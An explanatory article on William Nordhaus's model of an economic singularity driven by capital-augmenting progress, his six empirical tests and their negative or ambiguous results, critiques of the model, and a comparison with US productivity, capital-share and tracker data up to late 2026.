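# William Nordhaus's empirical tests for an approaching economic singularity

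## What is an economic singularity, and how does Nordhaus's model produce one?

An economic singularity, as William Nordhaus uses the term, is a point after which economic growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus is a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for bringing climate change into the study of long-run growth. He had compiled a record of what computation costs, going back to the nineteenth century. By his figures, the price of a standard computation, adjusted for inflation, fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. He then asked whether such a steep fall in one price has to speed up the whole economy.

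Nordhaus first published his analysis as a working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015). He revised it in 2017 (Nordhaus 2017), and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final version in 2021 (Nordhaus 2021). He wanted to explain the economic logic by which growth could run away, and to devise tests that would show whether this was happening in the United States. In 2015 he hoped the tests would serve as "a running scoreboard". In the introduction to the 2021 version, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he makes the stronger claim that they "can give early warning signs". He concludes that "the Singularity is not near", a reference to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

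The idea of a singularity came from computer science. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Nordhaus objects that this literature contains no explicit economics. It tracks particular processes, such as operations per second, but an economist has to weight each process by what people pay for its results. If computers take 2% of spending and improve by 10% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to growth. A singularity therefore depends on whether the 2% share rises as computing gets cheaper, which Nordhaus argues will happen only if information can replace other inputs or other goods easily enough.

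### How easily one thing replaces another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a firm spends $100 on software and $100 on clerks, and the price of software halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, the firm uses four times as much software per clerk and spends $200 on software for every $100 on clerks. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much per clerk, and its software spending falls to $71 for every $100 on clerks. With an elasticity of exactly 1, it uses twice as much per clerk, and the split of spending stays the same. When the elasticity is above 1, the input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of the budget, and economists call the two inputs gross substitutes.

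*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a review of growth models that include AI, gives an everyday example of each kind. Food and other goods replace each other poorly, so when food was scarce, people spent much of their income on it. Factory goods and handmade goods replace each other well, so as factory goods grew plentiful after the Industrial Revolution, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

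### Demand: a speed-up with a ceiling

Nordhaus applies this first to what consumers buy. In a simple example, two sectors, information and handicrafts, draw on the same pool of inputs. Productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Total consumption grows at the average of these two rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. If the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is 1.25, spending on information relative to handicrafts grows by (1.25 − 1) × 10%, or 2.5% a year. If information starts with 2% of spending, its share reaches about 2.6% after a decade, and this increase raises overall growth by about 0.06 percentage points. Nordhaus notes that information-processing equipment followed almost exactly this course in the decade after 2000.

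This is the Baumol effect, the change in overall growth that results when spending shifts between fast-improving and slow-improving sectors. The economist William Baumol emphasised the case in which slow sectors, such as live performance, take up a growing share of spending. Nordhaus calls the opposite case, in which spending shifts towards the fast sectors, "Baumol's cost euphoria". Even then, overall growth is an average across sectors, so it can't exceed growth in the fastest one. In the example, consumption growth rises towards a limit of 10% a year.

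In the first version of his paper, Nordhaus wrote that a singularity could arise from either the demand or the supply side. By 2017 he had restricted it to the supply side, where growth doesn't have the ceiling it has on the demand side.

### Supply: capital that produces more of itself

The supply-side model, which is the same in the 2015 and 2017 versions, is an ordinary textbook growth model with one alteration. Its first equation is

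Y = F(AK, L)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A measures how much work each unit of capital does. When A doubles, one computer does the work of two. All technical change in the model takes this form, known as capital-augmenting progress, and A rises at a steady rate that Nordhaus fixes from outside the model.

The second equation describes where capital comes from. Households save a constant fraction s of output, and these savings become new capital, so the capital stock grows at the rate sY/K. Putting the two together gives the growth rate of output:

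growth of Y = α × (growth of A + sY/K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, AK, rises by 1%. Under perfect competition, it equals the capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is one third and labour is constant, while A grows by 10% a year and the capital stock by 5%, then effective capital grows by 15% a year and output by a third of that, or 5%.

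What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, α stays constant. In the example, output and capital both keep growing at 5% a year, and rapid technical progress yields steady growth.

With an elasticity below 1, α shrinks towards zero as effective capital accumulates. Labour increasingly limits production, and output growth falls to the growth rate of the workforce. Output per worker stops rising, even though machines keep improving at the same rate.

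Above 1, α climbs towards one and the labour term fades out of the equation. Output becomes simply proportional to AK, so output per unit of capital rises in step with A. Writing h for the growth rate of A, the equation reduces to

growth of Y = h + sY/K

and the second term itself now grows at the rate h. Better capital yields more output, a fixed part of that output becomes more capital, and each new unit is better than the last. Take an economy that has reached this stage with h at 10% and a capital stock growing by 10% a year. It grows by 20% a year at first. The second term doubles roughly every seven years, so growth reaches 30% after seven years, 50% after fourteen and 90% after twenty-one.

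In a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that gross substitution alone allows capital to drive growth without any technical progress, but at a constant exponential rate. Growth accelerates only if technology, A, also keeps rising. In their September 2025 revision, they describe this acceleration as the number of robots doubling in the first year and tripling in the second.

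The nearest forerunner of the model is Herbert Simon's *The Shape of Automation* (1965). Simon, a pioneer of computer science and an economist, believed that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus attributes this mismatch to Simon's assumption that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant, which excluded the case where it rises.

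"Capital" in Nordhaus's model means only information capital: computers, communication equipment, software and related intellectual property. Nordhaus counts every other input as "labour", including factories, land and energy. The elasticity of substitution therefore has to exceed 1 between information capital and all of these inputs, which is a much stronger requirement than software replacing clerks.

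### The simulation and its two markers

The result surprised Nordhaus, so he ran a numerical example to check that it wasn't a mistake and wouldn't take millennia to appear. He held labour constant, let A grow by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Output growth changes little for decades, but after about 70 years it exceeds 200% a year, the upper limit of his chart.

Nordhaus uses two numbers from this exercise throughout his tests. He defines the arrival of the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, fast enough for output to double in under four years. In the simulation, this happens when capital's share of income passes about 80%. Under the growth equation, with α at 0.8 and A growing by 10% a year, output growth of 20% requires the capital stock to grow by 15% a year. The 80% figure is specific to this simulation, because a different saving rate or a different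 h would produce a different capital share at 20% growth. The 20% threshold was chosen for convenience, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, written for a philanthropic funder, uses 30%.

The quiet period is long because capital's share of income rises slowly. In a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of effective capital per worker. That fraction is the elasticity minus one, divided by the elasticity, or 0.2 when the elasticity is 1.25. For capital's share to rise from one third to 80%, the ratio must rise eightfold, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 1. Effective capital per worker must therefore grow by a factor of eight to the fifth power, or nearly 33,000. If it grows by 12% a year (10% from better capital and 2% from more of it), the ratio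 rises by 2.4% a year and the eightfold increase takes about 87 years. If the contribution from more capital rises to 5% a year, the time falls to about 69 years, and it falls further as growth speeds up.

The time needed also depends on the starting share. One third is a reasonable share for all capital, but information capital alone earns less. Starting from 5%, the share would take about 180 years to reach 80% with the same 12% growth.

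Growth of 20% a year also doesn't prove that a singularity in the original sense has begun. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines can do all the work but land, which is in fixed supply, still earns 5% of income. Its steady growth rate is 20 times the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. Before automation, when capital earns a third of income, the multiple is about 1.5. If total factor productivity grows by 1% a year, automation raises the economy's growth rate from 1.5% to 20%, Nordhaus's marker, but growth then stays at that rate instead of accelerating further.

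### Wages soar while labour's share vanishes

The simulation's second surprise is that wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, even though labour's share of income is heading for zero. Nordhaus compares the workers' portion to crumbs from increasingly huge mountains of cake.

The two results are compatible because, at an elasticity of 1.25, labour is still slightly useful alongside capital and becomes increasingly scarce relative to it. With a constant workforce, wages in this model grow at four fifths of the rate of output, so when output has multiplied by 32, wages have multiplied by 16 and labour's share of income has halved.

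However, as Trammell and Korinek point out, wages rise only if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. If the two are perfect substitutes, more capital does not raise wages. Nordhaus considers a mixed case, in which information capital perfectly replaces unskilled workers but not skilled ones. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of capital, while skilled wages rise steeply. In all of these cases, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, so most people's living standards would depend on who owns it and how governments tax it.

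### Faster without limit, but never infinite

When Nordhaus writes that "the growth of output is unbounded", he means the growth rate. Output itself remains finite at every date. In the earlier example, where growth starts at 20% a year and reaches 90% after twenty-one years, output after fifty years would be about 10^66 times its starting level, which is finite, though no real economy could reach it.

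Mathematicians call this double-exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek label it a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit over time. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a particular date, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. In Nordhaus's model, more output leads to more capital, but the rate at which A improves does not depend on output. Output can become infinite at a finite date only if the pace of improvement responds strongly enough to what has already been achieved. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that even with such feedback a Type II explosion is hard to obtain, because the time each round of improvement takes has to shrink towards zero.

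Summaries of the paper often lose this distinction. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, complains that Nordhaus does not draw it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which output becomes infinite in finite time and likens the result to Nordhaus's "supply-side singularity". It lists two substantial differences between the models, including that its own productivity term builds up inside the economy, but does not mention that output in Nordhaus's model never reaches infinity. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) errs in the other direction by describing his singularity as "extreme exponential growth". Exponential growth has a constant rate, but in Nordhaus's model the rate keeps rising.

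Nordhaus knew of models with the stronger kind of feedback, in which output funds research and research raises output. He set them aside because productivity growth had not accelerated and because they assume away diminishing returns to research. Unlike those that reach infinity at a finite date, his model has no built-in date to forecast. Estimating how far off the singularity is therefore requires choosing a growth rate that counts as arrival, and Nordhaus uses 20%.

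## What did the tests measure, and why did he conclude that the singularity is not near?

Nordhaus changed his list of tests between versions of the paper. In 2015 he had one demand-side test and six supply-side tests, and five of the seven came out negative. In January 2017 he dropped the supply-side tests on wages and on the price of capital goods, and added one on the elasticity of substitution and one on errors in the productivity statistics. He kept the demand-side test in the text but left it out of his summary table.

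The 2021 journal version has the same six supply-side tests as the 2017 revision, according to the list in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. Much of the data also appears to be the same, because several file names in Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) match those he credits in 2017. However, he last changed the productivity file in September 2019. The figures below come from the 2017 revision unless another version is named.

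| Test | 2015 result | 2017 result | Time to singularity (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards fast-improving goods | Negative | Negative, outside the summary table | – |
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Not on the list | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Positive | 100 years, plus or minus 20 |
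| Capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Negative | Negative | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Positive | Over 100 years |
| Productivity speeds up outside the IT industries | Not on the list | Negative | – |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Negative | Dropped | – |
| Wage growth speeds up | Negative | Dropped | – |

### Can capital replace labour easily enough?

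The model accelerates only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, and earlier research did not settle whether it is. Nordhaus lists estimates of about 1.25 from a study of recent decades and 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. He also cites a 2008 survey of the literature that favoured a value below 1.

He made his own estimates from official data on US non-farm business for 1948–2014. He compared capital's income relative to labour's with the quantity of capital relative to the quantity of labour. If capital per worker grows and capital's relative income grows with it, the elasticity is above 1, provided that nothing else is changing how income is split between them. On that assumption, he estimated an elasticity of 1.08. But technology may also have been shifting income steadily towards capital or labour. When he allowed for this by adding a time trend, the estimate dropped to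 0.66.

Nordhaus concluded that the elasticity is close to 1 and that the test is ambiguous. His model gives a reason to prefer the lower figure, which comes from estimates that include a trend. All progress in the model improves capital and none improves labour, and the trend is meant to account for that kind of steady bias. He ran six versions with a trend, using different periods and statistical corrections. All six gave values below 1, though in some the gap was too small to rule out chance. The higher figure is somewhat more credible if the official data already count a better machine as more capital, because the quantities then include the improvement and no separate trend is needed.

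The most important elasticity in the model is the one between information capital and everything else. To estimate it, Nordhaus compared changes in each type of capital's share of the total capital stock with changes in its relative price. His estimate for information-processing equipment is 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 for 2000–15. The estimate for software remains above 1 in the later period, at 1.25.

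These numbers are a weak guide because they show computers replacing other capital, such as buildings and vehicles, whereas the model requires computers to replace workers as well. The method also attributes every change in a share to the change in price, which gives absurd results when the price hardly changes, such as an elasticity of 387 for research and development in 1989–2000.

### Productivity growth

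If the economy were entering the accelerating phase, output would rise faster than measured inputs could explain. Nordhaus plots the growth that inputs don't explain, called total factor productivity growth, by decade from 1890 to 2014. It climbed from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970, averaging 1.0% a year in 2000–14. He calls the test "decidedly negative". He adds that a positive result would have been hard to interpret, since productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to information technology.

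### Capital's share of income

In the model, capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Nordhaus estimates that the actual share for the whole US economy rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by 0.47 points a year after 2000.

He then extended the later trend in a straight line to 80%, the level that marks the singularity in his simulation. At 0.47 points a year, capital's share reaches that level in 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the years he uses to fit the trend. That margin is too narrow, because the date implies that capital's share was about 40% in 2015, and the remaining 40 points would take 200 years at the pace he measured from 1990.

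A larger difficulty is that the series counts all income other than pay for labour, while the share in the model is income from information capital alone. The series includes depreciation, mineral royalties, the earnings of the self-employed, the rental value of owner-occupied homes, and profits that firms earn because they face little competition. A rise in house rents would therefore move the measured share towards 80% without bringing the economy any closer to a singularity. Nordhaus accepts part of this criticism, citing work that attributes much of the increase in the share to housing or measurement error, and he treats his estimate of the rise as an upper bound.

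### Capital compared with output

The model also predicts that the capital stock, with better machines counted as more capital, will grow faster and faster relative to output. Nordhaus tested this with official quality-adjusted figures and marked the result negative. The ratio of private capital to business output fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–90, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year in 2000–12. Information-processing equipment grew relative to output, but more slowly in each period, at 6.4% a year, then 5.5%, then 3.9%. The slowdown was much sharper for software, from 18.2% a year to 3.2%.

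The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which runs a monthly tracker of similar indicators, leaves out this test because it considers the predicted direction ambiguous. Once growth comes from accumulating capital, each unit of capital should yield more and more output, so the ratio of capital to output should eventually fall.

Both predictions are correct within Nordhaus's model, depending on how quality improvements are counted. If they are fully counted, the ratio rises about eightyfold as capital's share goes from one third to 80%, then levels off because the share cannot exceed 100%. If they are not counted at all, the ratio eventually falls as the machines improve. A slightly falling ratio is therefore evidence against the singularity only to the extent that the official quality corrections are accurate.

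### Two results that do not fit together

Nordhaus reports the rising capital share and the falling capital-output ratio as separate findings, one for the singularity and one against. In his model they cannot vary separately. With a constant elasticity σ, the two obey

α = a × (AK/Y)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where α is capital's share, AK/Y is the quality-adjusted capital-output ratio and a is a constant. At his elasticity of 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so the ratio moves with the fifth power of the share.

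Nordhaus does not compare the predicted capital-output ratio with the measured one, but his figures make this possible. A rise of 0.47 points a year on a share of about 40% is growth of roughly 1.2% a year. Five times that is 6% a year, so the capital-output ratio should have doubled between 2000 and 2012, but the measured ratio fell by about 2%.

The conflict remains for any elasticity above 1, because a rising share then requires a rising ratio. With an elasticity of 2, for example, the ratio should still have risen by about 2.4% a year. A rising share with a falling ratio fits an elasticity below 1, and in that case the model produces no singularity.

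Official data may have missed improvements in quality, but the missed gains would have to be very large, averaging 6% a year across all private capital, most of which is houses and other buildings. If they were all in information capital, they would have to be tens of percent a year on top of the gains already in the statistics.

Something else is more likely to have pushed up capital's share. Information capital grew by about 4% a year relative to output in 2000–12. At an elasticity of 1.25, that growth would raise its share of income by 0.8% a year. If it earned 5% of national income, the gain would be 0.04 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the increase Nordhaus measured. The date of 2100 therefore comes from extrapolating a trend that mostly reflects something other than the model's mechanism.

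### Information capital as a share of all capital

The other positive test avoids some of this trouble because it measures information capital directly. As the singularity approaches, nearly all capital should be information capital. Nordhaus measured shares of the private capital stock at current cost. The share of information-processing equipment rose from 1.8% in 1960 to 4.5% in 1990, then fell to 3.7% in 2012. The share of intellectual property, which covers software, research and development, and entertainment, rose from 2.8% to 4.6% to 6.4% in the same years.

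Together the two categories made up about 10% of the stock in 2012. Research and development accounted for more than a third of that, and computers for only half a percentage point. Nordhaus extended the growth of 1960–2012 and found that information capital would not reach 80% of the stock within a century. Most of that growth came before 1990. The combined share rose only from 9.1% to 10.1% between 1990 and 2012, and at that pace reaching 80% would take more than 400 years.

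The 80% marker does not really belong here, since it is a share of income in the simulation and Nordhaus applies it to a share of the capital stock. If information capital made up 80% of all capital, and capital as a whole earned 40% of income, information capital would earn about a third of income, far below the marker. There is also an error in the other direction, because information capital's share of capital income is probably higher than its share of the stock. Computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so they must earn more each year per dollar of value than buildings do.

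### Are the statistics missing the boom?

Several of these results depend on official productivity figures, and Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, thought the figures were wrong. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2015 that people underrate Silicon Valley "because we don't have a good way to measure it", a remark reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. If a phone improves and its recorded price does not reflect this, the statistics overstate inflation and understate growth.

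Nordhaus agreed that official statistics can miss improvements in product quality. As of 2016, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and took pictures roughly as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200. He roughly estimated that the extra photographs people took as a result were worth $25 billion in 2015, about a tenth of what consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access.

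Nordhaus replied that most such errors cannot hide growth in the economy as a whole, because businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If an airline's computers are better than the statistics show, the airline flies more passengers with the same recorded inputs, and the improvement is counted as productivity growth in air travel. Only unmeasured improvements in what consumers buy are missing from the total.

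For his sixth test, Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians were badly underrating IT, productivity should be growing fast, and perhaps speeding up, in the industries that use it. In official figures for 1987–2014, productivity growth among computer and electronics makers averaged 7.6% a year, far higher than in any other industry. Between 1987–2000 and 2000–14, productivity growth sped up in 14 of the other 33 industries he lists and slowed in 19. The industries that gained most included some that use a great deal of IT, such as data processing, but also fishing. He concluded that there was no broad acceleration.

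The 2017 revision contains an arithmetic slip in its estimate for the consumer share. Consumers' IT purchases come to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he considers an upper bound, and writes that measured overall growth would then be 0.025% a year too low. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times as much. The same appendix uses this method correctly a page earlier, where an error of 2 percentage points on a similar share of spending gives 0.05%.

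The corrected figure weakens Nordhaus's remark that the error "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown, since 0.25 percentage points is a quarter of the 1.0% growth he reports for 2000–14. But the correction still doesn't support the case for a singularity, because growth of around 1.25% a year would be slow, and correcting an error of constant size raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate.

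Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that mismeasurement predated the productivity slowdown and had not increased. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, also argued against attributing the slowdown to mismeasurement.

Part of the disagreement is about what GDP is for. In his slides *Measurement Challenges in High Tech* (2017), Varian observes that people use GDP as a stand-in for living standards, though everyone agrees it was not designed for that. Free maps and videos make people better off. Byrne and his co-authors reply that such benefits are not market production, and that gains outside the market are too small to make up for the slowdown within it. Nordhaus's singularity is a claim about output, so uncounted enjoyment of free services would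 not be evidence for it.

### Demand, prices and wages

For the demand-side test, Nordhaus asked whether consumers spend a growing share of their budgets on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, the share spent on such goods tended to fall slightly, which slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1% a year. The relationship reversed in 1990–2013, which would speed up growth, but the reversal was too weak to distinguish from chance. Among six groups of information products, shares rose in three, most for internet access, and fell in the other three.

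The two tests he dropped after 2015 had both been negative. Prices of capital goods other than computers were falling only slowly, and real wage growth in private business had slowed from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% in 2000–13, according to the 2017 appendix. Dropping these tests lost little information, because rapidly cheapening capital is closer to an assumption of the model than to a result, and wages in the model largely follow output, so the wage test mostly repeats the productivity test.

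### How others read the result

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the 2015 version in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He counted four of the six supply-side predictions as rejected because the data moved in the opposite direction, and added that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1. He noted that Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible model of a singularity, but thought it set "a good standard for future efforts". He asked whether anyone could produce a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better.

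Hanson's title suggests a different conclusion from Nordhaus's. If most of a model's predictions fail, it is natural to infer that the model does not describe the US economy of the time. That inference leaves open whether very fast growth could come soon by some other route. It also weakens the estimate of a century or more, because the 80% marker used for that estimate comes from the same model. In the 2021 introduction, Nordhaus calls "not near" a "tentative conclusion".

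Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper for the view that growth of 20% a year is 100 years or more away. It groups Nordhaus with a survey of economists whose median forecast was 2% annual global growth from 2010 to 2100, and with Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI will have little effect on US growth within ten years. It contrasts these views with work going back to Keynes in which capital can replace labour, including a 2001 model by Hanson in which explosive growth is highly plausible. Google DeepMind treats the question as unsettled and bases its safety planning on the assumption that AI could plausibly set off accelerating growth.

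## What do the same indicators show with data up to 2026?

Nordhaus's running scoreboard now exists as the Takeoff Tracker, a dashboard modelled on his tests that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched on 10 June 2026. Its research team consists of Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the lab; Connacher Murphy, a research manager there; and Philip Trammell, co-author of the review of growth models discussed earlier.

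### What the tracker measures

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps three of Nordhaus's six supply-side tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It leaves out the elasticity of substitution because estimates are hard to update and interpret. It also leaves out productivity growth that official accounts miss because no regular series exists, though it plans to build one. It omits the capital-output ratio because it is unclear whether the ratio should rise or fall as a singularity approaches.

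The lab splits information capital's share into three indicators: information equipment as a share of business equipment, software and research as a share of all private capital except housing, and software as a share of software and research combined. Nordhaus's percentages are lower because he divided by the whole private capital stock, including housing.

Seven indicators are new. Output growth, labour productivity (output per hour worked) and real interest rates should all rise in a takeoff. Interest rates should rise because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless the return is high. Primary energy use and electricity generation should grow with the stock of machines.

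The other two indicators measure how much of a product's price goes to capital across its whole supply chain. When someone buys a computer, part of the price goes to the maker's staff, part to its shareholders, and part to suppliers, who divide their portion in the same way. The lab adds up everything that goes to capital and calls the total, as a share of the price, the network-adjusted private capital share. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour at any stage, which is close to what drives growth in Nordhaus's model. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever sector has the highest.

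### How it grades the evidence

The lab compares each indicator with a simulation of how it would have moved if its trend had stopped in 2010. It fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how far and for how long the series tends to stray from it. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, all centred on the line's 2010 level. The lab counts the latest one-year average as strong evidence if it falls in the top 5% of simulated values, mild evidence if it falls in the next 15%, contradictory if it falls in the bottom 20%, and neutral otherwise.

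Under these rules, a trend counts as evidence if it continues. The lab intends this, and it suits a model in which capital's share rises slowly for decades. But an indicator can therefore get a "strong" grade without having sped up.

These were the grades on 1 July 2026:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private capital except housing |
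| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; highest such share in any sector; primary energy use |
| Contradictory | None |

Six of the twelve indicators are in the top fifth and none are in the bottom fifth. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance would put two or three in each. The difference is suggestive, but several indicators overlap, and the lab describes both strong ones as continuing their historical upward trends. Capital's supply-chain share in electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century. By this measure, production in which machines replace themselves without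 labour has come no closer.

In June the dashboard's target was explosive growth driven by AI. By July the lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker and broadened the target to any technology-driven change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution and far quicker, with explosive growth as the key example. The indicators and rules stayed the same, and the only grade that changed was for real interest rates, which went from neutral to mild. In both versions the lab finds no decisive evidence, and in the June version Trammell wrote that the macroeconomic data showed little sign of rapid automation.

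### What the official figures show

Total factor productivity in private business outside farming grew by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). It grew by 1.0% a year over 2019–25, faster than the 0.6% of 2007–19 but the same as the rate Nordhaus reported for 2000–14. Yearly growth in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series swung around the pandemic and recovery, from 3.9% in 2021 to −1.1% in 2022. It was then 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, so it slowed while generative AI was spreading.

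Nordhaus also asked whether productivity was speeding up in the industries that use IT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) shows that the overall pickup since 2019 comes largely from one industry, professional and technical services. Only 12 of 21 major industries had any productivity growth over 2019–24. Retail and agriculture led in 2024.

The share of business output going to workers was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started falling in 2001, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That is a fall of 7 to 12 percentage points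 over 25 years, or 0.3 to 0.5 points a year. Nordhaus found that capital's share rose by 0.47 points a year after 2000, so the trend has continued at about the same pace or a little slower.

A broader measure covers the whole economy but leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. On that measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

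The same official figures allow a rough check of two tests that the lab leaves out. In 2025 capital input grew by 2.7% and output by 2.6%, so capital barely grew relative to output. Real hourly pay rose by 1.4% in 2025 and by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, no faster than in Nordhaus's data.

The table shows these readings next to the values from Nordhaus's 2017 revision. Definitions differ somewhat between the two columns, so the direction of each indicator is safer to compare than its level.

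| Indicator | Nordhaus's value | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.0% a year, 2000–14 | 1.0% a year, 2019–25; 0.8% in 2025 |
| Labour productivity growth | Not among his tests | 2.2% a year since late 2019; 2.3% in 2025 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising 0.47 points a year after 2000 | 47.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026; up 0.3–0.5 points a year since 2001 |
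| Capital relative to output | Falling 0.2% a year, 2000–12 | Roughly flat in 2025 |
| Information equipment | 3.7% of private capital in 2012, down from 4.5% in 1990 | Share of business equipment back at its early-2000s level |
| Software, research and other intellectual property | 6.4% of private capital in 2012, up from 4.6% in 1990 | Share of software and research still rising |
| Real wage growth | 1.5% a year, 2000–13 | 1.4% in 2025; 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

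The mismatch between capital's share and the capital-output ratio, described in the previous section, persists. If capital's share is rising by 0.3 to 0.5 points a year from about 47%, an elasticity of 1.25 requires capital to grow 3% to 5% a year faster than output, but capital is growing at almost the same rate as output. Something other than the model's mechanism is probably still pushing workers' share down.

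### Did a productivity takeoff begin in 2025?

Brynjolfsson reads 2025 as the start of a takeoff in productivity, even though his own lab's tracker grades productivity growth as neutral. The case for his reading is that the economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employment grew by only about 0.1%. Those figures come from The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (February 2026), which nevertheless rejects the conclusion. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) also reports that growth strengthened after an unsteady start to 2025.

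The Economist replied that output growth has exceeded employment growth by two percentage points or more in nearly a third of years since 1950. It estimated productivity growth of about 1.9% for 2025, below the long-run average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts the figure higher, at 2.3%. But the bureau's figure for 2024 is 3.2%, so any takeoff that began in 2025 coincided with a slowdown in productivity growth. Growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1%.

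Since the end of 2019, US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, well above the 1.5% of 2007–19 but the same as the average since 1947. Growth has therefore recovered from an unusually weak period to a rate the country has often had before.

Revisions make it risky to rely on any one quarter or year. The bureau cut its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported, and later raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%. It also lowered its 2025 estimate for nonfinancial corporations from 2.9% to 2.1%, a cut as large as the gap between business productivity growth in 2025 and its 2007–19 average. Another revision is due on 8 December 2026.

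The workforce changed too. The Economist points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. This raises average productivity even if nobody becomes more productive.

Its most direct objection is that people were not using AI enough to produce a boom. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 points. Studies of real workplaces find that people are 15% to 30% more productive on average when they use it. Multiplying the increase in usage by these gains raises productivity by about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points, assuming workers use all the time they save productively. Half a point would matter a lot in an economy whose productivity grows by 2% a year, but it is far from a singularity. The calculation uses data only up to mid-2025,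 so it can't rule out a larger effect in 2026.

Federal Reserve economists review later evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), most of which they completed in June 2026. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they find the effects small so far and attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to factors that were present before generative AI spread. Older kinds of software may be one of these factors. In a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) cite their own forthcoming finding that making and using software accounts for about half of the acceleration in labour productivity since 2017. This would mean that information capital is raising growth, as Nordhaus supposed it could, but that the effect began years before ChatGPT.

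### Building data centres and earning from them

Investment in data centres has risen sharply, and Carollo and colleagues expect it to rise further. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found underlying productivity gains close to zero after removing the effect of such investment.

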